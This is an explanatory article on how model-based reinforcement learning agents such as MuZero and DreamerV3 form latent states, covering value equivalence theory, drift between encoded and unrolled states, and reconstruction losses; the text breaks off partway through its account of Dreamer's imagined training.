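# Learned latent states in model-based reinforcement learning: what they encode and how they are tied to observations

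## How an agent plans inside a learned latent space

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. Many recent model-based agents convert their observations into a latent state, which is an array of numbers inside a neural network. They then predict how this state changes with each action, rather than directly predicting the next screen image or board position.

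Researchers disagree about whether and how to tie the latent state to the agent's observations. Some train it only to support good decisions. Others also require that a second network be able to reconstruct the observations from it, or that the latent state predicted for a future moment match the one the agent computes when that moment arrives. Much of the debate is about MuZero, an agent DeepMind introduced in 2019 that uses neither requirement.

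### The basic terms

The *environment* is what the agent acts on, such as a video game or a board game with an opponent. Its *state* at each moment is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. The agent receives an *observation*, which may show only part of that state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a maze, where the agent sees only what is in front of it and the same door could be in many places. The agent then takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a single number such as the points scored in a video game, or +1, 0 or −1 at the end of a game of chess. A recorded sequence of real observations, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, uses that word only for real experience and uses "rollout" for a sequence that a model generates.

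A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each one. The *return* from a given moment is the sum of the rewards that follow, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every further step, so that later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if seventeen. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. Reward and value are easy to confuse. In chess, every reward before the last move is zero, but the value can change with each move.

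A *model* predicts how the environment will respond to an action. Model-based methods use a model to search ahead before each move or to generate imagined experience for training. Model-free methods instead estimate a policy or a value function from experience and act on the estimate. Murphy notes that model-free methods may need a great many interactions with the environment before they find a good policy. The appeal of using a model is that it can reduce that number.

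Some agents are given their model instead of having to learn it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), had the rules built in and searched with a perfect simulator. MuZero searches in a similar way but replaces the simulator with a learned network. De Vries and Voskuil, who later studied what the network learns, illustrate the change with tic-tac-toe, where AlphaZero tries out its moves in an actual game while MuZero tries them out inside a neural network.

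*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with no rules supplied beyond the list of legal moves in the current position. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2041% of a human tester's, compared with 1921% for R2D2, the strongest earlier agent, and it beat R2D2 on 42 of the 57. R2D2 was model-free, and until then agents with learned models had scored far below model-free ones on Atari.

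### Three functions

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks, trained together.

The encoder *h* turns observations up to the present moment *t* into a first latent state:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

MuZero's representation function takes only recent history as input, which is the last 8 positions in Go and the last 32 frames and 32 actions in Atari. It outputs a stack of 256 grids. In Atari each grid is 6 by 6, so an input of about 1.2 million numbers is reduced to a latent state of 9,216. In Go each grid is as large as the board, so the latent state has 92,416 numbers for a position on 361 points, which shows that latent states are not always compressed.

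The dynamics function *g* takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state:

$$(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

The superscript is the number of steps taken inside the model. *Unrolling* means applying *g* repeatedly, once for each action in a sequence, without any new observations. The function is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always give the same next latent state.

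The prediction function *f* reads a policy and a value off any latent state:

$$(p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The policy *p*, called the policy prior, is a first guess at good moves that the search then refines. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) describe the three quantities *MuZero* predicts as answers to three questions: how good is the current position, which action is best, and how good was the last action?

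The latent state's only purpose is to make those predictions. The 2019 paper calls it the "hidden state" and says it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". This freedom was meant to reduce how much the model has to maintain and predict.

### Searching a tree of latent states

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one node at a time and mostly explores the promising branches. Each node is a latent state, and each branch is an action. The root, *s*⁰, encodes the present. For each action *a* at a node *s*, the tree stores a visit count *N*(*s*,*a*), an average value *Q*(*s*,*a*), the policy prior's probability *P*(*s*,*a*), the predicted reward and the next latent state.

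One simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(s,a) + w \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(s,a)}, \qquad w = c_1 + \log\frac{n+c_2+1}{c_2}$$

The first term, *Q*, is the average outcome of earlier simulations that took this action. MuZero rescales it to between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the current tree, because Atari scores have no fixed range. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has tried less often. It is proportional to the prior *P*, grows with *n*, the total number of visits to the node's actions, and shrinks as the action itself is visited more. The factor *w* scales the bonus. With the published constants, *c*₁ = 1.25 and *c*₂ = 19,652, the logarithm has little effect, adding about 0.04 to the 1.25 after 800 visits.

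Suppose a node has two actions and 16 visits. Action A has 15 visits and an average value of 0.6, and action B has one visit and a value of 0.5. If the prior gives each action a probability of 0.5, A scores about 0.76 and B about 1.75, so the search tries B next. If the prior gives B a probability of only 0.02, A scores about 0.91 and B 0.55, so the search tries A again. A low prior can keep a branch almost unexplored for a long time, whatever the model would have predicted there.

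When the walk reaches an action that the search has not yet tried at that node, MuZero calls *g* once to produce a new latent state and *f* once to evaluate it, and adds the new node to the tree. It then passes the result back up the path. For a new node at depth *l*, the estimate at depth *k* is the sum of the predicted rewards between the two, plus the value at the new node, all suitably discounted. Two rules give it, applied from the new node upwards:

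$$G^l = v^l, \qquad G^k = r^{k+1} + \gamma\, G^{k+1} \quad \text{for } k < l$$

Each *Q* on the path is the running average of these estimates. In the original experiments, MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then chose a real action based on how often the search had visited each action at the root.

Observations enter the search only at the root. After 800 simulations in Go, the tree contains one latent state encoded from a real board and 800 produced by the dynamics function. AlphaZero's simulator excluded illegal moves throughout the tree and stopped at finished games. MuZero checks legality only at the root, and its search can continue past the end of a game. It relies on training to make the network give illegal moves a low prior and finished games a constant value.

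### What training compares with data

MuZero stores the games it plays, together with the results of its searches. A training step picks a moment *t* in a stored game, encodes the observations up to that moment, and unrolls the model for *K* steps along the actions that the agent really took. In the original work *K* was 5. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, adds up the prediction errors at every step:

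$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here θ stands for the parameters of all three networks, and the last term penalizes large parameter values. The reward term starts at *k* = 1 because no action precedes the first latent state.

The reward target *u* is the reward the environment gave. In Atari, the value target *z* is an *n*-step return with *n* = 10, which adds the discounted rewards observed over ten steps to the search's value estimate for the position reached after them. In board games, *z* is the final result. The policy target π is each action's share of the visits at the root of MuZero's search from that position. Although the network helps produce this policy target, Schrittwieser (2020) argues in *MuZero Intuition* that the search combines many value estimates, so its visit counts make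 a better policy than the prior that guided it, and training moves the prior towards them.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) stress in *What model does MuZero learn?* that MuZero does not train its model to predict the next state or observation. The latent state that *g* returns has no target of its own, so training changes it only indirectly. For example, an error in a reward, value or policy at step 3 sends a correction back through three applications of *g* and into *h*. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, call this learning the transitions implicitly, and contrast it with methods that penalise errors in the predicted latent state itself.

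### Two routes to the same moment

A small case makes the omission concrete. Take Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and unroll the model for two steps. In the stored game the agent moved the paddle left and then kept it still, and on the second step the ball broke a brick worth one point. Training encodes the screens up to *t*, applies *g* to "left" and then to "stay", and makes these comparisons:

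| Latent state | Prediction | Target from the stored game |
|---|---|---|
| *s*⁰ | policy *p*⁰ | visit shares of the search at *t* |
| *s*⁰ | value *v*⁰ | *n*-step return from *t* |
| *s*¹ | reward *r*¹ | observed reward, 0 |
| *s*¹ | policy *p*¹ | visit shares of the search at *t*+1 |
| *s*¹ | value *v*¹ | *n*-step return from *t*+1 |
| *s*² | reward *r*² | observed reward, 1 |
| *s*² | policy *p*² | visit shares of the search at *t*+2 |
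| *s*² | value *v*² | *n*-step return from *t*+2 |

For example, suppose the return is shortened to *n* = 2 and the search at *t*+2 estimated a value of 10. With the Atari discount of 0.997, the value target for *v*⁰ is 0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.994 × 10, or about 10.94.

That makes eight comparisons. With five steps there would be seventeen, or twelve in a board game, where MuZero omits the reward term. The stored game also includes the screens at *t*+1 and *t*+2, but none of the eight comparisons uses them.

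Those unused screens give the agent a second way to compute a latent state for *t*+2. It can pass the observations up to *t*+2 through the encoder, which gives the *encoded state*, or it can encode the observations up to *t* and apply *g* twice, which gives the *unrolled state*. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, write the first as $s_{t+2}$ and the second as $s_{t+2}^{(2)}$, where the bracketed number is the number of unrolled steps.

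The loss connects the two states only through their outputs. A training step that starts at *t*+2 compares the policy and value that *f* computes from the encoded state with the same targets that the table lists for *s*². Training thus pulls both sets of outputs towards the same numbers, but it never compares the two arrays, and *f* can return the same policy and value from very different arrays. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) points out that no loss term keeps the two states close, and they did diverge in its experiments. The gap between them is called *drift*. It cannot build up over a whole game, because MuZero encodes a fresh observation before every real move and starts a new tree from it. Within one tree, though, every node below the root is an unrolled state and can drift.

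Besides drift, a latent state can fail to resemble the world in two other ways. The Breakout state may lack some information, such as the digits of the score display, which do not affect future points. Or it may contain the ball's position in an arbitrary code spread over thousands of numbers, which nobody could read without training a decoder. A good decoder makes the position readable, but it cannot recover digits that the encoder discarded, and training one on a finished agent does not bring the unrolled state any closer to the encoded one.

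## The case for leaving latent states free of meaning

MuZero's designers could have tied its latent states to the stored screens, but they left the states free because they expected this to improve planning.

Schrittwieser and colleagues train the model only on reward, value and policy so that it has less to store and predict, and so that its whole capacity goes to the numbers used in the search. This training also leaves the agent free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

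Earlier model-based agents usually learned a representation of the environment, then learned a model of how that representation changes, and then planned with the model. The paper calls this separation a problem because the earlier stages are not optimized for planning and modelling errors can compound during planning. Some of those agents predicted future screens pixel by pixel, which makes search too slow in large problems. Others planned in a latent space but trained it to reconstruct the screen, which still uses most of the model's capacity on detail that may not matter. DeepMind (2020) illustrates the point by saying that it is more useful to know an umbrella will keep you dry than to model the pattern of the raindrops.

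On Atari, MuZero beat SimPLe, the best earlier model-based agent, in every game. Unlike MuZero, SimPLe predicted screens, but the two agents also differed in how they planned and how much they played, so the result is weak evidence about latent states.

Models were trained through their value predictions before MuZero. The Predictron did this for settings with no actions to choose. Value iteration networks built the value iteration planning algorithm into a neural network and learned the model that the algorithm used. TreeQN did the same with a small search tree. Value prediction networks came closest to MuZero because they unrolled a model along real action sequences and trained it to match the rewards that followed, but they had no policy prior to guide the search.

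### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a theory of what these systems have in common. It starts from the Bellman operator, the basic step of many planning methods. For a policy π, the operator takes any function *v* that gives each state a number and returns an updated one:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

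Here *A* is the action that π chooses in state *s*, and *S'* is the next state. Suppose a corridor has five cells, entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. If the policy always moves right and *v* gives cell 4 a value of 1, the updated value of cell 3 is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Repeating the update from any starting function converges to the policy's true value function *v*<sub>π</sub>.

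A learned model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, and so its own operator, written with a tilde. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if the two operators always agree on those sets:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The model can be wrong about anything that does not show up in these updates. Adding a policy or a function to the sets can only shrink the class of models that pass. Adding a function that is a weighted sum of functions already in the set does not rule out any more models. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model passes, or no model at all if the agent cannot represent a perfect one.

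Grimm and colleagues also give a limit on how much freedom remains. Suppose the rewards are known, there are |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, and the sets contain *m* suitably independent policies and *k* linearly independent functions. The number of transition probabilities that can still vary freely is then at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

Suppose there are 4 states, 2 actions and 2 policies, "always take the first action" and "always take the second". The model needs a probability distribution over the 4 next states for each of the 8 state-action pairs, or 32 probabilities in total. Each distribution must add up to 1, so only 24 of these probabilities can be chosen independently.

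| Functions in the set (*k*) | Upper limit from the formula | Free numbers, counting the sums to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 24 |
| 1 | 24 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The formula ignores the sum-to-1 constraints, so at *k* = 1 it gives 24, which is no better than having no functions. The last column accounts for these constraints. Because they already determine what the model does to a constant function, the column assumes that, up to *k* = 3, no weighted sum of the functions is constant across states.

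In this small example, three functions determine the whole model, so the freedom that value equivalence allows soon runs out as functions are added. In Go, which has more positions than any training run could visit, a manageable set of functions still leaves an enormous class of acceptable models.

### Why not simply fit the data?

The usual way to learn a model is maximum likelihood, which selects the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. This works well if the agent can represent the true environment and has enough data. When the agent can't represent the environment, any model it learns will have errors, and maximum likelihood doesn't take into account how those errors affect planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the agent can represent one exactly.

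An environment with three states illustrates the problem. Arriving in state 1 gives a reward of 1. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, so the best plan is to stay in state 1 as often as possible. From state 1, action *a* leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and action *b* with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The agent's simple model must give states 1 and 3 the same probability, so it cannot represent action *a*.

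| | Chance that *a* stays in state 1 | Chance that *b* stays in state 1 | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.4 | *a* |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | *b* |
| Value equivalence | 0.5 | 0.4 | *a* |

The maximum-likelihood model correctly assigns a probability of 0.4 to reaching state 2, and assigns 0.3 each to states 1 and 3. The value-equivalent model assigns zero to state 2, far from the true 0.4, but this error is harmless because states 2 and 3 are equally good. In the long run, action *a* yields about 0.71 per step and action *b* about 0.63.

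No model in this class matches the environment's values exactly, because the class cannot represent 0.6. If action *a* instead led to states 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each, the value-equivalent model would be exact. The maximum-likelihood model would give staying a probability of 0.25, and planning with it would still select *b*.

The paper then compares the two methods in three small environments. In Catch, which has 250 states, the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball. In Four Rooms, which has 68, it walks through connected rooms to a rewarded corner. In cart-pole, which has infinitely many, it pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. For each environment, the researchers collected 1,000,000 transitions with a policy that acted at random and fitted models to the data by both methods. They then planned with each model and scored the resulting policies in the real environment. They repeated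 this 30 times.

The experiments also limited the models' capacity. In Catch and Four Rooms, every transition had to pass through one of a few intermediate groups of states, so the model could not store a separate distribution for each state. In cart-pole, both models were neural networks with a similar restriction, and the conventional one minimised the squared error in the predicted next state.

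In one set of tests, the functions for value equivalence were the true value functions of randomly chosen policies. Value equivalence did better in every case, most clearly when capacity was tightest. This gave value equivalence an unfair advantage, however, because computing true value functions requires a perfect model of the environment. Further tests removed the advantage by using functions that the agent could represent by itself, such as groupings of similar states in Catch and randomly initialised networks in cart-pole. Value equivalence still did better, in some cases by a considerable margin.

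These results support the claim that a small model should focus on value, but they do not extend it to large models, because the advantage ought to fade as a model becomes able to represent the whole environment.

### Proper value equivalence and MuZero's loss

Somebody still has to choose the functions. With too few, the model may not be good enough for planning, and with too many it has to describe everything, including details that have no effect on reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, remove the choice. They compare the model and the environment after *k* Bellman updates and let *k* grow without limit. Since the updates turn every starting function into the policy's value function, the only remaining condition is

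$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

Many different models can meet this condition even when Π contains every policy. An optimal policy in any of these models is also optimal in the environment, because every policy has the same value in both. This guarantee only requires Π to contain all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. If Π left out even one of them, the guarantee could fail, because that one might be the only optimal policy.

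Such models can behave very differently from the environment. The researchers sampled one for Four Rooms and found that it made many diagonal moves, which the environment does not allow, although every policy had its correct value. Their proofs contain a more extreme case, in which two states alternate, with a reward of 1 for leaving the first and 0 for leaving the second. With γ = 0.5, their values are 4/3 and 2/3. A model in which each state leads only to itself gives the same values if the reward per step is 2/3 in the first state and 1/3 in the second.

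MuZero's loss would rule out that frozen model, because it also compares each predicted reward with the observed one. Grimm and colleagues show that MuZero's loss sets a ceiling on the error in proper value equivalence:

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{MuZero's loss}\big] \;\ge\; \big(\text{error in proper value equivalence for } \pi\big)^2$$

Here *C* is a positive constant and π is the policy that generated the training data. To simplify MuZero, the proof uses squared errors instead of the Atari version's cross-entropy, treats the search's value estimates as equal to the network's, and assumes that value errors are not concentrated in a few rarely visited states.

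The inequality explains why training on rewards and values can produce a model that is useful for planning, but it is much weaker than the guarantee of optimal play because it covers only one policy rather than every deterministic policy. This matters because a search is useful precisely when it considers actions that the current policy would seldom take. If the environment involves chance, the observed returns also vary even when the predictions are perfect, so neither the loss nor the ceiling can fall to zero.

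The researchers tried to narrow the gap by storing earlier versions of the agent's policy and training the model to predict their values too. They describe the resulting improvement in median score on 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames of play, as small but significant. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but the original MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, and it is unclear whether the benefit would last that long.

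Grimm and colleagues assumed in 2020 that the agent already knows the environment's state, and left open what states would result if the agent had to learn them, as MuZero does. Their theory therefore describes which models are good enough for planning, but it does not determine what the models' latent states will look like.

### Three ways to be right about value and unlike the world

Now the corridor also has a lamp, which is on or off with equal chance at every step, whatever the agent does, and never affects movement or reward. In cell 3 the best action is to move right and the value is 0.9, whether the lamp is on or off. A latent state that holds only the cell number therefore predicts every reward, value and policy as well as one that also records the lamp. Leaving out the lamp is an example of the *missing information* gap.

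Grimm and colleagues prove a general version in *Proper Value Equivalence*. If the state consists of two parts, and the value of every policy depends only on the first, a model can give the second part any behaviour and still have the correct value for every policy. A model in which the lamp is always on is one example. This model would fail the original definition of value equivalence if the set of functions included one that equals 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Moving right from cell 2 gives no reward, so the correct update there is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while the always-on model gives 0.9. The loss does not favour keeping the lamp in the state, but a large network might keep it anyway.

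Even a latent state that contains everything may be in an *arbitrary code*. Let *T* be any invertible map on latent states, so that *T*⁻¹ undoes it. Now replace the three functions of the model:

$$h' = T \circ h, \qquad g'(s,a) = T \circ g\big(T^{-1}(s),\, a\big), \qquad f' = f \circ T^{-1}$$

In the middle formula, *T* applies only to the next latent state, not to the predicted reward. The new encoder produces *T*(*s*⁰) instead of *s*⁰. At each step, the new dynamics function undoes *T*, applies *g*, and then applies *T* again, so the latent state after *k* steps is *T*(*s*<sup>k</sup>). The new prediction function undoes *T* before making its predictions. Every predicted reward, value and policy therefore stays the same. The tree search uses only these predictions, so it chooses the same moves.

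In the corridor, *T* could relabel cells 1 to 5 as 2, 5, 1, 3 and 4. Moving right from cell 3 to cell 4 then changes the latent state from 1 to 3. In a real agent, *T* could mix thousands of numbers so thoroughly that none of them corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

Some codes are easier to learn than others. With the ordinary labels, moving right means adding 1, while the scrambled labels require a lookup table. MuZero's loss also includes a small penalty on large parameters, and this penalty may differ between codes. Training may therefore tend towards orderly codes, but its prediction targets do not require them. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) similarly argues that when an agent learns a policy from imagined experience, its success shows that the latent state has captured structure relevant to behaviour, but not that the state's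 meaning is transparent.

Tian and colleagues found a precise form of this freedom in linear quadratic Gaussian control, a classical problem in which the state changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. Their method learns latent states by predicting costs. Once the state is expressed in suitable units, rotating or reflecting it leaves those costs unchanged, so the method can recover the state only up to a rotation or reflection. Because they assume that every part of the state eventually affects the cost, their result shows that a latent code can be arbitrary even when no information is missing.

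The recoding above changes the encoder and the dynamics function together, but they can also use different codes. Suppose the encoder represents cell 4 as 4, while the dynamics function adds 100 to every cell number it produces. If the dynamics and prediction functions both ignore the hundreds in their input, every prediction is correct. But unrolling "right" from cell 3 gives 104, while encoding the observation from cell 4 gives 4, so the *drift* is 100.

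Drift can also be harmful. A dynamics function can produce latent states that no longer encode the agent's position correctly, and then the predictions are wrong as well. A loss that compares only predictions penalises this kind of drift but not the harmless kind.

Tian and colleagues also encountered mismatched codes. When their MuZero-style method predicts costs only one step ahead, the encoder and the dynamics function may learn different rotations of the state. They note that MuZero avoids this problem by predicting several steps ahead, which forces the dynamics function to take its own output as input. That is a strong restriction in their linear setting, where one matrix must handle every latent state. A neural network can more easily treat two codes differently, as in the example with the hundreds.

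### What happens when the task changes

Value equivalence depends on the reward function. Suppose the designer changes the corridor so that stepping into cell 5 gives a reward of 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The agent can also stand still. If it can see the lamp, its best plan in cell 4 is to wait until the lamp is on. The value there is 1 with the lamp on and about 0.82 with it off, or 0.91 on average. An agent whose latent state omits the lamp cannot tell when to wait, so its best option is to move at once, for an expected reward of 0.5.

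Training a new prediction function on the old latent states would not help, because they no longer contain information about the lamp. The encoder has to change as well. The other two gaps are less serious here, because a new prediction function can learn to use information about the lamp even if it is in an unfamiliar code, or if encoded and unrolled states contain it in different codes.

A defender can reply that the set of functions can cover more than one task. The Predictron, for instance, learned value functions for several pseudo-rewards, extra signals that stand in for rewards. If one of these depended on the lamp, a latent state that left out the lamp would no longer be enough to predict them all. This works as long as the designer can guess which tasks will come up. An agent that might face any task would need to predict so much that the original advantage would disappear.

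Defenders can also point out that any model of limited size must leave something out, even one that reconstructs observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a visually accurate model can still miss structure that affects reward. A ball that covers a few pixels may decide the game but add very little to the reconstruction error. Tian and colleagues likewise describe reconstruction as prone to distraction by the background.

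This reply is strongest when the model's capacity is scarce. A model with room to represent both the ball and the lamp would lose little by keeping the lamp, and it would be better prepared for a new task. Finding out how often that matters in practice requires evidence about generalisation, which these examples do not provide.

### What happens when the model is only roughly right

The guarantees so far apply to models that meet their conditions exactly, which a trained network is unlikely to do. Grimm, Barreto and Singh, who developed the theory, write in *Approximate Value Equivalence* (2022) that "relatively little is known about the planning performance of models" that fail the exact conditions, and they set out to bound the resulting loss in performance.

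Suppose that, in every state and for every policy, the model's *k*-step Bellman update is within ε of the correct one. Suppose also that the value functions used in training are themselves only estimates, with errors of at most ε<sub>v</sub>. If the agent follows the policy that is optimal in the model, its loss of value in the real environment, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

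$$\frac{2\,\big(\varepsilon + 2\gamma^k \varepsilon_v\big)}{1-\gamma^k}$$

With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997 and *k* = 5, the denominator is about 0.015. If the value functions are perfect, the loss is at most 1.3 when ε is 0.01 and at most 134 when ε is 1. If ε is 0.01 and the value functions also have an error of 0.01, the loss is at most 4.0. For comparison, no value can exceed 333 if rewards are at most 1 per step.

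A nearly exact model is therefore nearly optimal, so the theory still applies when training falls slightly short. The bound is harder to apply to MuZero, because it requires small errors in the worst state and for every policy, while MuZero learns from the games its own policies produce. Whether its models are accurate enough elsewhere has to be measured, as He and colleagues have done.

The same paper qualifies the advice to add more functions. Its experiments in Four Rooms varied both the model's capacity and the number of functions it had to match, using functions with random values between −10 and 10. Among the smallest models, some that had to match fewer functions planned better than others that had to match more. Adding functions made these models less accurate on each one. This supports the case against giving a small model extra things to predict, but anyone making that case faces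 the same problem if they want to prepare a small model for many future tasks.

For linear quadratic Gaussian control, Tian and colleagues go further and prove that learning from costs alone can lead to nearly optimal control. Their guarantee applies to a finite amount of data from a single trajectory. It bounds the gap between the learned controller's cost and the lowest possible cost, and this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*T*, where *T* is the length of the trajectory.

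They also describe the drawbacks of this approach. A single cost per step carries less information than a full observation, and the cost is a quadratic function of the agent's history, which makes it harder to fit. Compared with standard methods that learn from the observations, their method needs more data as the problem's dimension grows and a longer initial period before the guarantee applies.

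The theorem gives the same rate for a version that trains the dynamics to predict the next encoded state directly, so it is no reason to prefer unconstrained transitions. Even the MuZero-style version, unlike MuZero itself, aligns the two rotations by fitting a matrix that maps each predicted latent state onto the state encoded from the next observation.

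## The case for making latent states reconstruct observations

Rewards can be rare, but an observation arrives at every step. A standard test for agents in the video game Minecraft is to mine a diamond. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, with rewards at twelve milestones along the way. Until an agent reaches the first milestone, every reward and value target is zero, so a model can predict them all perfectly even if it gives every screen the same latent state. Each screen contains thousands of numbers that the model could learn to predict.

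Reconstruction also prepares an agent for tasks that haven't been specified yet. If a decoder has to use the latent state to reconstruct an image of a corridor with a lamp, the state must encode the lamp, and the agent can use that information if the reward later depends on the lamp.

### A decoder added to MuZero

A decoder *d* is a network that turns a latent state back into an observation. Guei and colleagues train one together with MuZero, adding up its errors over the unrolled steps:

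$$L_d = \sum_{k=0}^{K} l^d\big(o_{t+k},\, d(s^k)\big), \qquad L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_d$$

The reconstruction loss *L*<sub>d</sub> compares each real observation with the one decoded from the latent state for that moment. The coefficient λ<sub>d</sub> weights this loss relative to the reward, value and policy losses. Guei and colleagues set it to 1 for Go and Gomoku and to 25 for Atari, where the images are harder to learn. For Atari, they also added a consistency loss.

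In the two-step Breakout example, adding a decoder lets training use the stored screens at *t*+1 and *t*+2, which MuZero did not use. The decoder outputs a 96-by-96-pixel image in three colours for each of the three latent states, which adds 82,944 targets (27,648 per image). The prediction errors pass back through the decoder into the dynamics function and the encoder, so they change what the latent states contain. A post-hoc decoder does not change the latent states, because it is trained after the agent is frozen. The tree search does not use the decoder, so planning takes no longer than before.

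Summing over unrolled steps trains the latent state to include information that the current observation lacks. A single Breakout screen does not show which way the ball is moving, so a latent state without the ball's direction could still reproduce that screen. To draw the next screen, the decoder needs the ball's next position, which the dynamics function can compute only if the state includes the direction.

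de Vries and colleagues use a similar loss but decode only the unrolled states. They expected it to help most early in training, when transitions carry more information than sparse rewards, and thought the value targets could take over later. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also added a reconstruction loss to MuZero, and found the model slightly more accurate but the agent's behaviour much the same.

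The decoded images do not have to be good. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a robot's world model with a decoder on every predicted latent state. The decoder's only purpose is to make the states retain visual information. When they fed the decoded images back to the large pretrained network that proposes the robot's actions, the robot did worse than when it planned with the latent states directly. They blame this partly on reconstruction errors.

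This method handles randomness poorly when the model is deterministic, as MuZero's is. No model can predict the next setting of the corridor's random lamp, and a deterministic one trained on squared error does best by predicting a half-lit lamp, so its unrolled state describes a corridor that never occurs. If "off" is 0 and "on" is 1, the squared error on every lamp pixel stays at 0.25 however long training lasts.

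### Dreamer

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn mainly by reconstruction and whose models can represent chance. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe its third version, DreamerV3. The model is a *recurrent state-space model*, and its latent state has two parts. One is a memory *m*<sub>t</sub> (the paper writes *h*<sub>t</sub>), which the model computes deterministically from the past. The other, *z*<sub>t</sub>, is a random sample from a set of discrete categories:

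$$\begin{aligned}
m_t &= F(m_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
z_t &\sim q(z \mid m_t, o_t) \\
\hat z_t &\sim p(z \mid m_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The distribution *q* takes the current observation into account, while *p* predicts the same latent variable from memory alone. During training on stored experience, the model uses *z*<sub>t</sub>, the sample from *q*. When it simulates the future, it has no observation, so it uses a sample from *p* instead. Other networks use the memory and the sample to predict the reward *r*<sub>t</sub>, a flag *c*<sub>t</sub> for whether the episode continues, and the observation itself.

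The training objective adds up five terms at each step:

$$L = \sum_t \Big[ -\log p(o_t \mid m_t, z_t) - \log p(r_t \mid m_t, z_t) - \log p(c_t \mid m_t, z_t) + L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{rep}} \Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is large when the decoder gives the real observation a low probability. The next two do the same for the reward and the continuation flag. The last two use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts samples from another:

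$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \text{KL}[\,\text{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\,]\big), \qquad L_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\ \text{KL}[\,q\,\|\,\text{sg}(p)\,]\big)$$

Here sg is the stop-gradient, which treats its argument as constant. *L*<sub>dyn</sub> therefore trains the prediction *p* to match the observation-informed *q*. *L*<sub>rep</sub> makes *q* easier to predict and has a tenth of the weight of *L*<sub>dyn</sub>. Neither loss has any effect once the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

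Suppose one category records whether the lamp is on, *q* gives probability 1 to the lamp being on, and *p* gives each setting a probability of 0.5. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 nats. If nothing else in the corridor is unpredictable, this is below the threshold, and the model can record the lamp without a penalty from *L*<sub>rep</sub>. With two independent lamps, the divergence is 1.39 nats, which is above the threshold, so *L*<sub>rep</sub> favours dropping some of the information while the reconstruction loss favours keeping it.

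Earlier versions of Dreamer needed different amounts of pressure towards predictable states in different environments. Complex scenes with detail irrelevant to control needed more, and simple graphics in which single pixels matter needed less. Hafner and colleagues report that the threshold and the small weight together let them use one setting across environments. Reconstruction also guards against collapse, because an encoder that ignored the observation would make *q* perfectly predictable but leave the decoder unable to reconstruct the observation.

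The agent learns its policy in imagination. Starting from a latent state from stored experience, a policy network called the actor chooses an action, the model updates its memory and samples the next *ẑ*, and the process repeats over a horizon of 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each imagined state. The return that both networks learn from mixes the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates:

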